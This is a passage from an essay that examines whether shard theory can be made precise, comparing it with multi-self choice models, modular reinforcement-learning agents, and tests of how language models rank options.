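Other critics doubt that shard theory is a distinct theory that could be made precise. Fabien Roger asks whether "sharding" is a way of describing any neural network in terms people can understand, or a claim that networks are of a particular kind. He also asks what it predicts that the ordinary picture of reinforcement and supervised learning doesn't. Ngo is harsher, regarding the literal content of shard theory as a restatement of what many machine learning researchers already assume, that neural networks are collections of heuristics.

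Turner has conceded part of this. He says it may have been a mistake to call the present version a theory, though he still thinks it makes informal predictions. Suppose an agent learns to solve mazes in which the exit is red and always in the right half. A network with a single goal would pursue that goal everywhere. Turner expects the trained agent to go right when nothing red is in sight and to go to red squares when it sees them, and to do both competently. This prediction could fail, so the theory has some content. But it doesn't favour shards over rationales, because two rankings and a rule that chooses between them based on whether anything red is visible would predict the same behaviour.

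Shard theory claims that people learn their values, but the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, whom Chan cites, argues that many human values are too heritable for the theory to be right. Defenders reply that a trait can be heritable without genes specifying it directly. Mathematical ability, for example, is probably heritable, but genes don't encode knowledge of algebra. They may instead affect how readily certain parts of the brain learn. Heritability and learning are therefore compatible, but if genes do affect learning in this way, a person's history of rewards explains her values less completely.

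### Older models with similar parts

The criticism that shard theory is unoriginal is fairly convincing. Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of simple parts long before shard theory. In 1999, Sutton, Precup and Singh described "options" in reinforcement learning, which are learned routines that a higher-level controller can switch on and off. One critic of Pope and Turner's essay wrote that most of its true claims had already appeared in work on predictive processing and on multi-agent models of mind. The critic found the new claims mostly confused and complained that the new vocabulary makes existing research harder to find.

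Kaj Sotala responded to Chan's summary with a more specific case, his own earlier model, in which subagents send competing bids to a selection mechanism. The mechanism picks a winner partly by reinforcement learning and partly by how well each subagent has predicted events. Many of these subagents are inactive most of the time, and some just carry out habits. Chan accepted that this model was closer to shard theory than to the subagent models he had been discussing, and said he should have reviewed it.

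Turner has said that some people who claimed to have already had the idea didn't seem to understand it. He takes the older talk of heuristics to mean a collection of shallow statistical rules, whereas shard theory is about how heuristics interlock and gradually build up intelligence. But when another critic pointed out that the theory skips from simple reflexes to shards that negotiate like rational agents, Turner agreed there was a substantial gap. He said he had burned out before getting past the introductory material and had turned to experiments instead.

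The older work is useful for building a formal model, whether or not shard theory is original. For instance, Sotala's selection mechanism is more definite than Pope and Turner's bidding, although it is another rule that picks one winner.

The definition has not become much more exact since. The Alignment Forum's page *Shard Theory*, last edited in January 2026, still gives only a verbal definition. A later forum post, *What should we think about shard theory*, calls for a fresh assessment now that AI models write out much of their reasoning, which gives an imperfect view of how they reach decisions. Its author also wonders whether the theory is meant to hold only until the more agent-like shards take control.

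### What a model can fail to match

We can fault a formal model of shards only for contradicting shard theorists' claims. They claim that a value's influence varies in strength, depends on the inputs reaching a circuit, and comes from past reinforcement. A fixed list of rankings represents none of these properties, whatever rule combines the rankings.

The objection that rationales act one at a time is weaker. Pope and Turner describe several shards being integrated, which counts against the multiple-rationale model, but they haven't stated a rule that the model breaks. Chan's toy example also follows one shard at a time, and the published definition doesn't rule it out as a model of shards. This vagueness also limits what defenders of shard theory can claim, because an agent's behaviour doesn't confirm the theory if they choose a combination rule only after seeing that behaviour.

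## The case for combining several evaluations in each decision

A model can let several evaluations affect each choice, rather than using one at a time. If each evaluation assigns every option a number, a rule can combine those numbers into a decision. Economists and reinforcement-learning researchers have written down several such rules.

Unlike strict rankings, numbers can also represent how far steak is above chicken, and they allow ties, so a juice evaluation can give stacking blocks and banging a spoon the same value.

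### A rule that changes with the menu

The simplest rule adds up the numbers, perhaps after giving each evaluation a fixed weight. Like Udell's sum, this produces a single overall ranking, so the agent's choices satisfy IIA. This rule therefore can't explain the customer who switches from chicken to steak when frog's legs are on the menu. A combination rule that explains his switch has to depend on the menu.

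*Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) studies a large class of menu-dependent rules from economics, psychology and marketing. These rules treat an agent as several "selves", each with its own utility function, and combine their utilities into one score for each option. Other economists have the selves bargain, as de Clippel and Eliaz do in *Reason-based choice*.

One menu-dependent rule gives a utility function more weight when the options on the menu differ more by its standard. Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2019), in *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation*, trace weights of this kind to a 1969 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Suppose that the customer cares about price and taste, and that higher numbers are better:

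| | Price | Taste |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 4 |
| Steak | 0 | 6 |
| Frog's legs | 1 | 0 |

The weight of each column is the gap between its highest and lowest number on the menu. When the menu is chicken and steak, price has a weight of 3 and taste a weight of 2. Chicken scores 3 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 17 and steak scores 3 × 0 + 2 × 6 = 12, so he orders chicken. He dislikes the taste of frog's legs so much that adding them to the menu raises the weight of taste to 6. Chicken now scores 33, steak 36 and frog's legs 3, so he orders steak.

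Price and taste both affect every order, and the rule determines how much each counts. The same numbers and rule predict his choice from all seven menus, whereas the multiple-rationale model doesn't specify which ranking applies to a menu.

### Five reasons for every mistake

Ambrus and Rozen show that even if the researcher specifies exactly how the selves' preferences combine, a multi-self model typically has no testable implications unless the researcher also limits the number of selves.

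Their argument counts an agent's violations of IIA. Roughly, a menu counts as a mistake if the agent passes over an option on it that they choose from a larger menu. (The exact definition adds a condition on the size of the menu, which they need for counting.) The restaurant customer makes one mistake, on the menu of chicken and steak. An earlier version of the paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, shows that, outside exceptional cases, at most five reasons, or utility functions, are enough to explain each mistake.

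This result requires the combination rule to be scale-invariant, meaning that if we multiply all the utilities by the same positive number, all the scores change by a common factor and the choice stays the same. The rule in the restaurant example meets this condition because doubling every utility also doubles every weight, which makes each score four times as large.

The main step in the proof, as Rosenfeld and colleagues restate it, is to find a few utility functions that together favour one option on one menu and are neutral on all the others. For the restaurant rule, these five will do:

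| | Chicken | Steak | Frog's legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Function 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Function 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Function 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Function 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When all three dishes are on the menu, each function has a weight of 2 and each dish scores 10. Chicken and frog's legs tie at 5 when they are the only two dishes, and steak and frog's legs tie at 7. But chicken beats steak 9 to 7 when those are the only two.

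We now add a sixth function that gives steak 2, chicken 1 and frog's legs 0. It breaks every tie in favor of the dish the customer orders. On the menu of chicken and steak, it gives steak only one point more than chicken, so chicken still wins 10 to 9. The six functions therefore produce the same orders as price and taste did.

The same method works for any number of options. Suppose the agent takes x from a menu A, and A is a mistake. We give x the numbers for chicken, the rest of A the numbers for steak, and everything outside A the numbers for frog's legs. The five functions then favour x on A and on any smaller menu inside A that contains x, and are neutral elsewhere. If one of those smaller menus is also a mistake, we give it five functions of its own and scale them up until they outweigh the first five.

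Five functions are enough for this rule because being neutral on the other menus means satisfying only four equations, one for each of the two other pairs and two for the full menu. We can always adjust the scales of five functions to satisfy all four equations without setting every scale to zero. This leaves chicken and steak tied only in unlucky cases.

Unlike price and taste, the five functions don't describe anything a customer cares about. The bound is also very loose. Nine rankings are enough for any choice function on ten options, but an erratic agent could make hundreds of mistakes on the 1,023 menus, and at five functions per mistake, the bound would be in the thousands.

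The result matters for shard theory because Chan asked its defenders for a formalism, including a rule for combining bids. Even with such a rule, an agent's choices could rarely refute the model unless the defenders also limited the number of shards. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves. This information will be hard to get if, as Pope suspects, shards are only dense regions of a continuous distribution.

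### Learning the combination rule

Rosenfeld and colleagues turned these models into a method for predicting what people click on. Their model gives option x on menu A the score

g(x, A) = w₁(A)φ₁(x, A) + … + wₖ(A)φₖ(x, A).

Each φ compares x with a reference point that depends on the menu, and counts a shortfall more heavily than an equal gain. Each w is the weight of one evaluation on that menu. Neural networks compute the weights and reference points, and training adjusts them and the evaluations to improve the predictions.

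Rosenfeld and colleagues list the multiple-rationale model as a special case in which a softmax function produces the weights. Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. If one number is much larger than the others, almost all the weight goes to one evaluation, which effectively determines the choice. Selecting one ranking is therefore an extreme form of combining several, and a model can lie anywhere between the two.

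They tested the method on flight bookings, hotel reservations and news recommendations, using 24 evaluations and 10,000 examples in each trial. For flights, the full model predicted the chosen option 45.4 per cent of the time, compared with 40.4 per cent for a general-purpose neural network for sets and 38.4 per cent for a standard model that satisfies IIA. For hotels, the full model scored 31.5 per cent and its best competitor 31.3, and for news the figures were 38.0 and 37.7. The hotel and news gaps are about the size of the standard errors, so the method has a clear advantage only on flights.

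About 90 per cent of the gain in accuracy came from the first four evaluations. For privacy reasons, the data contained very little information about individual users, and one model had to cover them all, so any one traveller may not weigh up four things. If some travellers cared only about price and others only about arrival time, their pooled choices could look like those of one person who cared about both. The flight result shows that menu-dependent weights help to predict a crowd's choices, but it is weaker evidence about any one person's values.

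### Doughnuts and mirrors

Baker's *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* applies a similar idea directly to shards. Baker's complaint about shard theory is that nobody can attach numbers to its concepts, which makes it difficult to prove any particular explanation wrong. In his example, an agent has one shard that bids for doughnuts and another that bids for being thin. The size of each shard's bid depends on what is nearby:

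| Context | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut next door | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Nothing remarkable | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the agent is in a room with a doughnut and a mirror, and there is another doughnut next door. Baker considers both adding and multiplying each shard's numbers to get its bid. Adding gives the doughnut shard 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 and the thinness shard 1 + 1 + 10 = 12. Multiplying gives them 50 and 10. The doughnut shard bids higher either way, but if the agent followed each shard with a probability proportional to its bid, it would follow the doughnut shard 57 per cent of the time under adding and 83 per cent under multiplying.

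The two methods can put different shards ahead. If both doughnuts are next door, adding gives the doughnut shard 11 and the thinness shard 12, while multiplying gives them 25 and 10. The answer also depends on how much the second doughnut counts, and Baker suspects that it counts for less than the first. If it doesn't count at all, multiplying gives the doughnut shard 5 and the thinness shard 10, which puts the thinness shard ahead.

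However, adding and multiplying only determine the strength of each shard's bid. The model also needs a rule for turning the two bids into an action, which Baker does not specify.

He proposes to study these questions by training a neural network to move around a grid in which any square may hold a doughnut or a mirror. The network might earn 1 point for eating a doughnut but lose 10 points several steps later, and it might earn half a point for avoiding a room that contains a doughnut. Researchers could then see which numbers and which method of combining contexts best predicted its behaviour.

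In the comments on the post, Baker explains what would count against such a model. Suppose we describe an agent in a maze as having one shard that bids for going towards cheese and another that bids for going to the upper right corner. The contexts might be the distance from the cheese and the time since the start. The description fails if no consistent function from these contexts to bids predicts the agent's moves accurately. It also fails if the function that does predict them doesn't compress the observations, for instance because it just lists the agent's move in every situation.

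The second condition is essential because a long enough list would pass the first, just as enough utility functions can explain any set of choices. But Baker doesn't say how much compression is enough, and his test can only reject one proposed set of shards and contexts at a time, so someone who believed in shards could always propose another.

The discussion under the post adds the restriction that shards should be reasonably farsighted and roughly maximize expected utility. This makes the model easier to refute, but it departs from Pope and Turner's claim that most shards optimize only as much as a thermostat does.

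### Adding up action values

Reinforcement-learning researchers have built agents that combine several evaluations and learn each one from reward. These agents estimate action values (Q-values). An action value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then continues with its usual behaviour, with later rewards counting for less.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided an agent into modules. Each module has its own reward function and learns its own action values. A central arbitrator adds up the modules' values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. For the baby with the juice and the waving adult, the values might be these:

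| | Juice module | Attention module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl to the juice | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Crawl to the adult | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Point at the juice and hold out both arms | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The baby points at the juice and holds out both arms, although neither module gives that action its highest value. Russell and Zimdars say their design has advantages over designs in which each module only recommends an action. One advantage here is that the arbitrator can choose this combined action. If it received only the two recommendations, it would have to choose between the juice and the adult.

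In any one state, the totals rank the actions, so the baby's choices satisfy IIA as long as the modules' values stay the same. Her choices can still change when her inputs do. If someone hides the pouch, the juice module's values may fall and she may crawl to the adult. So the context is the state the modules receive as input, which is much closer to what shard theory means by the word than a menu is.

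The method works only if the modules learn in the right way. Russell and Zimdars recommend an algorithm called Sarsa. When the agent takes action a in state s, module i adjusts its value Qᵢ(s, a) towards

rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′),

where rᵢ is the module's reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The action a′ is the one that the whole agent takes next, which the arbitrator normally chooses because it has the highest total, as *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. If we add up these targets for all the modules, we get the target for a single learner that receives all the rewards. The modules' values therefore add up to the right total, and Russell and Zimdars show that the agent learns a policy that is optimal overall.

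Q-learning, a common alternative, replaces Qᵢ(s′, a′) with the module's own highest value in the next state. Each module then learns as if it will control the next action. Suppose the baby can crawl to the juice for a reward of 10, crawl to the adult for a reward of 9, or wait where she is, and that γ is 0.9. The juice module values waiting at 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the attention module values it at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The total of 17.1 is higher than the value of crawling to either the juice or the adult, so she waits at every step.

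With Sarsa, if she would crawl to the juice next, waiting is worth 9 to the juice module and nothing to the attention module, so she crawls to the juice at once. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the problem the "illusion of control", a term from Russell and Zimdars. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues avoided it with a modified form of Q-learning that provably converges to an optimal policy and to the correct values for each type of reward. They explained an agent's decisions by showing how it traded off these types of reward.

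### Whose numbers are bigger

Adding up values makes sense only if the modules use comparable scales. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) tested this on a simulated bunny that has to find food and avoid a wolf. One module gained 1 point when the bunny ate and lost 0.1 at each step when it didn't. The other lost 1 point when the wolf caught the bunny and gained 0.1 at each step when it didn't. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, an agent that added up the action values performed noticeably worse, because it gave too much weight to avoiding the wolf.

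No arbitrator can avoid every problem of this kind. Simpkins and Isbell describe an earlier proof by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, which applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to modules. If there are at least three actions, no rule can handle every possible set of modules, follow the modules when they all agree, satisfy a version of IIA, ignore changes in the scale of any one module, and never let a single module decide everything. (Ambrus and Rozen's scale invariance is a weaker condition, since it only concerns scaling all the utilities together.)

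Sensitivity to scale is a serious problem for programmers who want to combine modules written by different people, but it is less serious for shard theory. Shards activate in degrees, so increasing a shard's numbers should increase its influence, and a rule that ignored scale would prevent this. The modeller still has to explain why different shards use the same scale. Pope and Turner could answer that the same reward system strengthened all of them, but they haven't shown that this would make the shards' bids comparable.

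Simpkins and Isbell solved the programmers' problem by giving the arbitrator its own reward and letting it learn which module should control the bunny in each state. The wolf module chooses the action when the wolf is close, and the food module does when the wolf is far away. Multiplying one module's rewards no longer harmed the agent's performance. But this agent follows one module at a time, just as the agent in the multiple-rationale model follows one ranking at a time. Whether an observer could distinguish it from an agent that combines the modules is a separate question.

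### Four needs on a grid

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, asked whether separate modules help an agent learn. Their simulated agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It had to maintain four internal levels, much as an animal maintains its levels of food and water. Each level started at 0.5, had a target of 5, and fell a little at every step. The agent could see only the squares around it and learned over a single run of 30,000 steps.

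One version of the agent was a single neural network that learned from one combined reward. The other had four networks, one for each level. All four received the same inputs, but each earned reward only for bringing its own level closer to the target. As in Russell and Zimdars' design, the agent added up the four networks' action values. Each version had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. Dulberg and colleagues gave both versions the discount factor that worked best for the single network.

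Each module's reward was the reduction in the squared distance from its target. Moving from 4 units below the target to 3 earned 16 − 9 = 7, while moving from 1 unit below to the target earned 1. A module's influence on the agent could thus grow smoothly as its level fell further below its target, like the craving of the man with the candy bar.

The modular agent needed much less deliberate exploration. Reinforcement learners usually take many random actions at first to avoid settling too early for a mediocre strategy. The single network did better when this random phase was longer, but the modular agent needed almost no random phase to do at least as well as the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need provides exploration for the other modules. When one need sends the agent across the grid, the other three modules learn about places they might never have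 led it to.

They then tested how the agents coped with a sudden change by fixing one of the four levels at 20 halfway through the run, far outside the range the networks had encountered. The single network became much worse at maintaining the other three levels and did not clearly recover, whereas the modular agent was hardly affected.

The formula for the combined reward may explain part of this difference. The single network's reward depended on the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of all four distances. A level fixed at 20 is 15 units from its target, and 15⁴ is 50,625, which dominates the sum. Suppose two of the other levels are on target and the agent brings the third from 2 units below its target to 1 below. If the fourth level were also on target, the agent would earn a reward of 3. With that level fixed at 20, it earns about 0.03. The modules' rewards don't shrink like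 this, because each depends on only one level. A single network that received the plain sum of the modules' rewards would also avoid this problem, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of having separate modules.

The modules also learned by Q-learning, which makes them vulnerable to the illusion of control. The discount factor of 0.5 probably reduced this problem. With that factor, the baby who could wait between the juice and the adult would value waiting at only 0.5 × (10 + 9) = 9.5, so she would go to the juice.

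A later paper by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports simulations in a wider variety of environments. The modular agents again explored without outside prompting, coped better with changing environments, and kept performing well as the number of conflicting needs increased. The paper suggests that these benefits may explain why people have long described humans as having "multiple selves". The simulations give a reason why learning or evolution might favour separate evaluators, but they can't show that the separation would arise by itself, because the researchers built it into their agents.

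### Who draws the boundaries

Dulberg and colleagues set the number of modules by giving their agent four needs, and they tied each module to one need by rewarding it for that need alone. Baker likewise has to name the doughnut shard and the thinness shard before he can give them bids. In Pope and Turner's theory, however, training produces the boundaries between shards, if there are any. Modules also differ from shards in subject matter, since a module estimates its own future reward, whereas the baby's juice-shard is about juice.

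Some methods leave more of the division to learning. In *Modular self-organization*, three modules learned to divide six navigation tasks, two each, but the designers had chosen the number of modules. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) trained networks using only a shared reward for a team of two players. In a game where the players picked up and returned objects, the networks learned to credit most rewards to the player who had earned them, but the networks already had a separate component for each player.

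*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) goes further and presents a method that learns to split up a reward without prior knowledge of the task. Designers therefore don't have to specify what each part of the reward is for. But the split is meant to help the agent learn a good policy more efficiently, so the parts need not correspond to lasting concerns such as juice or attention.

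Most modular agents can't acquire a new module. *Cooperative and Competitive Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* describes an agent that learns which of several ready-made modules to rely on. The paper acknowledges that the agent will do badly if none of them suits the task, and calls for a way to add and delete modules. A formal model of shards would need this ability from the beginning, because the baby in Pope and Turner's example has no juice-shard until she has tasted juice.

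## What choices alone can reveal about how values interact

Simpkins and Isbell's bunny follows one module at a time, while Russell and Zimdars' agent adds up the values of all its modules. The designers know this because they built the agents. An observer would have to infer it from the agents' choices, which can be exactly the same under both designs.

### When a sum looks like a ranking

Like Udell's sum, a weighted sum of utilities gives a single ranking as long as the weights stay fixed and no options tie. An agent with fixed weights therefore satisfies IIA, and one ranking explains all its choices.

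If the weights depend on context, meaning the inputs that reach the evaluators, then each context has its own ranking. A model with one ranking per context will match the weighted agent's choice from every menu in every context. The same is true of Baker's shards if the surroundings fix their bids for each plan and the agent acts on the totals. Any record of choices that fits the weighted sum therefore also fits a set of such rankings.

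The reverse also holds, since selecting one ranking is the same as combining evaluations with all the weight on one of them. We can even split a single ranking into two evaluators that the agent never had, by choosing any numbers for the first and letting the second be whatever we must add to put the total scores in the right order.

This equivalence requires the weights to stay fixed within a context. It doesn't cover the restaurant customer who cares more about taste when frog's legs are added to the menu, because describing his choices takes two rankings even if nothing else about the evening changes.

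### Sharing a pizza

The two models differ in how much they need in order to fit the same behaviour. Suppose a man is sharing a pizza with a friend. He can keep any portion x from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so he has 11 options. One evaluator gives √x for what he eats and another gives √(1−x) for what his friend eats, so the first few bites count for more than the last few. His score for keeping x is

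w√x + (1−w)√(1−x),

where w increases with his hunger.

The score is highest where a little more pizza for him adds as much as it takes away through his friend, which means that w/√x = (1−w)/√(1−x). Squaring both sides and solving for x gives his ideal portion:

x = w²/(w² + (1−w)²).

At w = 1/2 he keeps half the pizza, and at w = 2/3 he keeps 0.8 of it. As w rises from 0 to 1, his ideal portion rises smoothly from none of the pizza to all of it, so he chooses each of the 11 portions at some level of hunger.

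He chooses from the same full menu every time. Each ranking has only one option at the top, so explaining his 11 choices takes 11 rankings, while the weighted model uses two evaluators and one weight. (The upper bound of N − 1 rankings, here ten, doesn't apply because it is for choice functions, which have only one choice per menu.) Worse, 11 rankings with different portions at the top would fit any choices he made.

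A modeller who wants the correct ranking for every weight needs still more. As w rises, each pair of portions swaps places exactly once. There are 55 pairs, but some swap at the same value of w, so the order changes 45 times, which gives 46 rankings.

The square roots matter because if the evaluators gave x and 1−x instead, he would keep everything whenever w was above 1/2 and nothing whenever it was below. Two rankings, one on which more is better and one on which less is better, would then reproduce all his choices. Nobody could tell from those choices whether he weighed his friend's dinner against his own or ignored one of them. The same is true if the menu offers only the whole pizza or none of it. An experimenter who wants to tell selection from combination therefore has to offer compromises and vary the context gradually. One compromise isn't enough, since a man who keeps half may be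 following a single ranking that puts fairness first.

### What the list doesn't predict

The weighted model also predicts what the man will do at weights where nobody has observed him. If w is 0.6, for example, it predicts that he will keep 0.7 of the pizza. A bare list of rankings makes no prediction for a new context, because it has no rule for choosing which ranking applies.

But the observer has to know the weight before the choice. If the only way to learn that w is 0.6 is to see the chooser keep 0.7, the observer has predicted nothing. An observer who knows only that w rises with hunger can still make a weaker prediction. If the chooser keeps 0.5 after a big lunch and 0.8 after no lunch, he should keep between 0.5 and 0.8 after a small lunch.

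Even when the weight w is unknown, one choice helps to predict others. The man keeps 0.8 of the pizza from the full menu only if w is between about 0.64 and 0.71. Keeping half always scores about 0.71, and keeping all of it scores w. So if he keeps 0.8 from the full menu, he will prefer half the pizza to all of it when he is equally hungry. A ranking with 0.8 at the top could put those two portions in either order.

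An economist could add rules to the list, such as one that orders the rankings by their top portions and has the man move from one to the next as he gets hungrier. This would give the "structured" explanation that Kalai and colleagues ask for, and it would also predict something between 0.5 and 0.8 after the small lunch. But it wouldn't settle the choice between half and everything. A list with enough rules to settle every such choice would be a longer way of writing the weighted model.

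The models also differ when one evaluator is removed. If the man stops caring about his friend's dinner, the second term disappears and he keeps the whole pizza. If he stops caring about his own, he keeps none. None of the 11 rankings corresponds to his concern for his friend, so deleting a ranking can't represent the loss of that concern. Deleting the ranking with 0.8 at the top, for example, would leave him unable to keep 0.8 from the full menu, which would be a strange result of no longer caring about his friend.

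### More than forty rankings for one voter

Kalai and colleagues make a similar point with a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale. They define his choices only for ballots with an odd number of candidates, so there is always a middle one. They prove that, with N candidates in all, the number of rankings needed to explain his choices is more than N − 6√N and at most N − √N + 1. For 100 candidates, that is more than 40 and at most 91.

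Ninety-one rankings are enough if the candidates are numbered from left to right, candidates 10 to 100 each come first in one ranking, and candidates 1 to 9 each come second in at least ten of those rankings. If he picks candidate 5, for example, at most four candidates on the ballot are to the left of 5, so at most four are to the right. At least six of the ten rankings with 5 in second place then have a first choice who isn't on the ballot, and 5 is the best available candidate under each of them.

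Forty rankings are too few to explain the voter's choices. Kalai and colleagues show that we can assume the candidates at the top of the rankings are neighbours on the scale. At least 30 of the other 60 candidates are therefore on one side of them, and we take the nearest ten of these. Each ranking has one favourite among the ten, so some candidate z is the favourite in at most four rankings. We make a ballot of all ten and the candidates who top those rankings, then add others on either side until z is the median. The voter picks z, but no ranking explains this choice. The rankings that favour z among the ten each have their top candidate on the ballot, and the others, at least 36 of them, prefer another of the ten.

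Kalai and colleagues think two opposed rationales may explain this voter better, but they don't give a rule for balancing them. De Clippel and Eliaz study one that works. For each option, the agent counts how many others on the menu it beats in each ranking. The lower of the two counts is the option's score, and the agent chooses the option with the highest score. If one ranking runs from left to right and the other from right to left, the five candidates on a ballot have counts of 4 and 0, 3 and 1, 2 and 2, 1 and 3, and 0 and 4. The median wins with a score of 2, and it also wins on any other ballot with an odd number of candidates.

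De Clippel and Eliaz use the rule to explain a well-known pattern in consumer choice. Two apartments cost the same, but A has better schools and B is closer to work. In a typical experiment, people divide about equally between A and B. Most people choose B if the experimenter adds an apartment that is worse than B in both respects but closer to work than A. They also tend to choose B if the new apartment is closer to work than B but has worse schools. Under the rule, A and B both score 0 at first, and either addition raises B to 1. These effects alone don't show that anyone is balancing, since two selected rankings can explain any choices one person makes among three apartments.

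With more options, the rule is testable. De Clippel and Eliaz give conditions that choices meet exactly when some pair of rankings could produce them under this rule. The choices also largely identify the pair. Every menu has a smallest group of options that both rankings place above everything outside the group. The choices determine how the two rankings order the options in that group, but not which ranking is which. These results require fixing both the rule and the number of rankings beforehand. Ambrus and Rozen show that fixing the rule alone would usually not be enough.

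Explaining someone's choices can also take many rankings when they have few values and nothing to balance. Kalai and colleagues describe a recruiting officer who has one ranking of all possible candidates for an academic job. He hires the best candidate from whichever field has the most applicants. If there are 12 fields, explaining his choices takes 12 rankings, each of which moves one field to the top of the same basic order. An observer who treated each ranking as a value would count 12 values, but the officer has only one standard of quality and a rule for choosing the field.

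### What frequencies add

A choice function can't represent the baby crawling to the juice on some days and to the adult on others. If an observer can't tell which inputs changed, the useful record is how often the baby goes to each.

Such frequencies can vary because the people in a group have different preferences or because one agent's preferences change from one occasion to the next. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes these two cases and argues that such data can't test the standard theory of choice under risk without some restriction on the randomness. The frequencies can also vary when an agent with one stable ranking makes mistakes, perhaps because some options are hard to compare.

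*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) compares two of these explanations, a mixture of rankings and difficulty of comparison. An agent with a single scale of value and no especially hard comparisons should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if it usually takes A over B and B over C, it takes A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. A sum of evaluations with fixed weights satisfies this condition if the same kind of random noise affects every option.

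A mixture of rankings has to satisfy a different condition, which is that the frequencies with which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A must add up to between 1 and 2. Each ranking makes one or two of these three statements true, because making all of them true would create a cycle, and making all of them false would create a cycle in the other direction.

The two explanations therefore allow different patterns. Suppose people choose A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent and A over C only 60 per cent. The frequencies of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A then add up to 2.2, and no mixture of rankings can produce a total above 2. A single ranking can produce this pattern if A and C are hard to compare. Now suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. A mixture of three equally common rankings can produce this cycle, but no single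 ranking can, however hard the comparisons are.

Si applied these tests to data from an earlier experiment in which 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. 84 per cent chose KitKat over M&M's and 58 per cent chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, but only 61 per cent chose KitKat over Fruit Snacks. For each explanation, the table gives the share of all possible groups of snacks whose choice frequencies the explanation fails to fit.

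| Snacks in the group | One ranking | One ranking, some comparisons harder | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41.8% | 4.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 85.6% | 13.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 26.4% | 0% |

The mixture fits better even though it is more restrictive. With five options, it allows 4.8 per cent of all possible patterns of frequencies, compared with 11.7 per cent for one ranking with harder comparisons. The results were similar for a larger set of online judgements about which of two distorted images looked more like the original. Mixtures fit more than 99 per cent of the groups of images.

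The mixing is probably between people, so this result supports the multiple-rationale model less than it seems to. In another part of the snack experiment, each person compared Fruit Snacks and M&M's with a 3 Musketeers bar, ten times each. Twenty-six of the 31 gave the same answer to each question all ten times. Nine of them always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, and six always had the opposite order. Stable differences in taste between people are enough to produce the frequencies, so the result isn't evidence that any one person has several rankings. The image data don't identify who made which judgement, so they can't show whether the mixing is within or between people either.

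Even if all the choices came from one person, a mixture of rankings wouldn't show that the person selects a ranking. Suppose the man with the pizza has a different level of hunger each day. On any one day, the weight in his weighted sum is fixed, so the sum gives a ranking, and over many days his choices are a mixture of rankings. His choice frequencies have to pass the same test as those of an agent that picks one of its shards at random, as in Chan's toy example, provided each shard ranks all the options.

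The frequencies can still rule out a short list of rankings. Suppose w is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. When offered everything or half, the man keeps everything only when w is above 0.71, which is 29 per cent of the time. When offered everything or nothing, he keeps everything half the time. If he instead switched at random between a selfish ranking and a generous one, using each equally often, he would take the larger portion half the time from both menus. If all three portions were available, he would never keep half, whereas the man who weighs his values does so on 41 per cent of days. To match that man on these three portions, the modeller has to add two rankings with half at the top, and finer portions require more rankings.

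### Asking one agent many times

With language models, researchers can avoid mixing different people's choices together, since they can put the same question to one model repeatedly or read the probability of each answer. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that a model's choice is in effect a distribution over two options, and that this variability alone doesn't make the model irrational. The model could rank values in one fixed order and sometimes depart from it by mistake.

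Recent evidence seems to conflict on whether a single ordering is enough to explain a language model's choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted one utility ranking per domain to the choices of each of seven language models, across four domains (religions, animals, countries and policies). The rankings predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent. But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found violations of strong stochastic transitivity in every model and dataset it examined, which no single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise on each option could explain.

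Both findings can be right, because accuracy depends on which option a model chooses, while strong stochastic transitivity depends on how often the model chooses it. In the earlier example with frequencies of 90, 90 and 60 per cent, a single ranking predicts the more common choice from every pair, but the frequencies still violate strong stochastic transitivity. The violations also don't establish that there are several orderings, because Si's work shows that one ordering can produce them when some comparisons are harder.

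Some irregularities in choices have little to do with values. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that cycles were rare, with transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1. But some models strongly favoured an option because of its position in the list. Adding options to the menu also changed the relative odds of the existing options most in those models. An observer unaware of the position bias might mistake these changes for a combination rule whose weights change with the menu.

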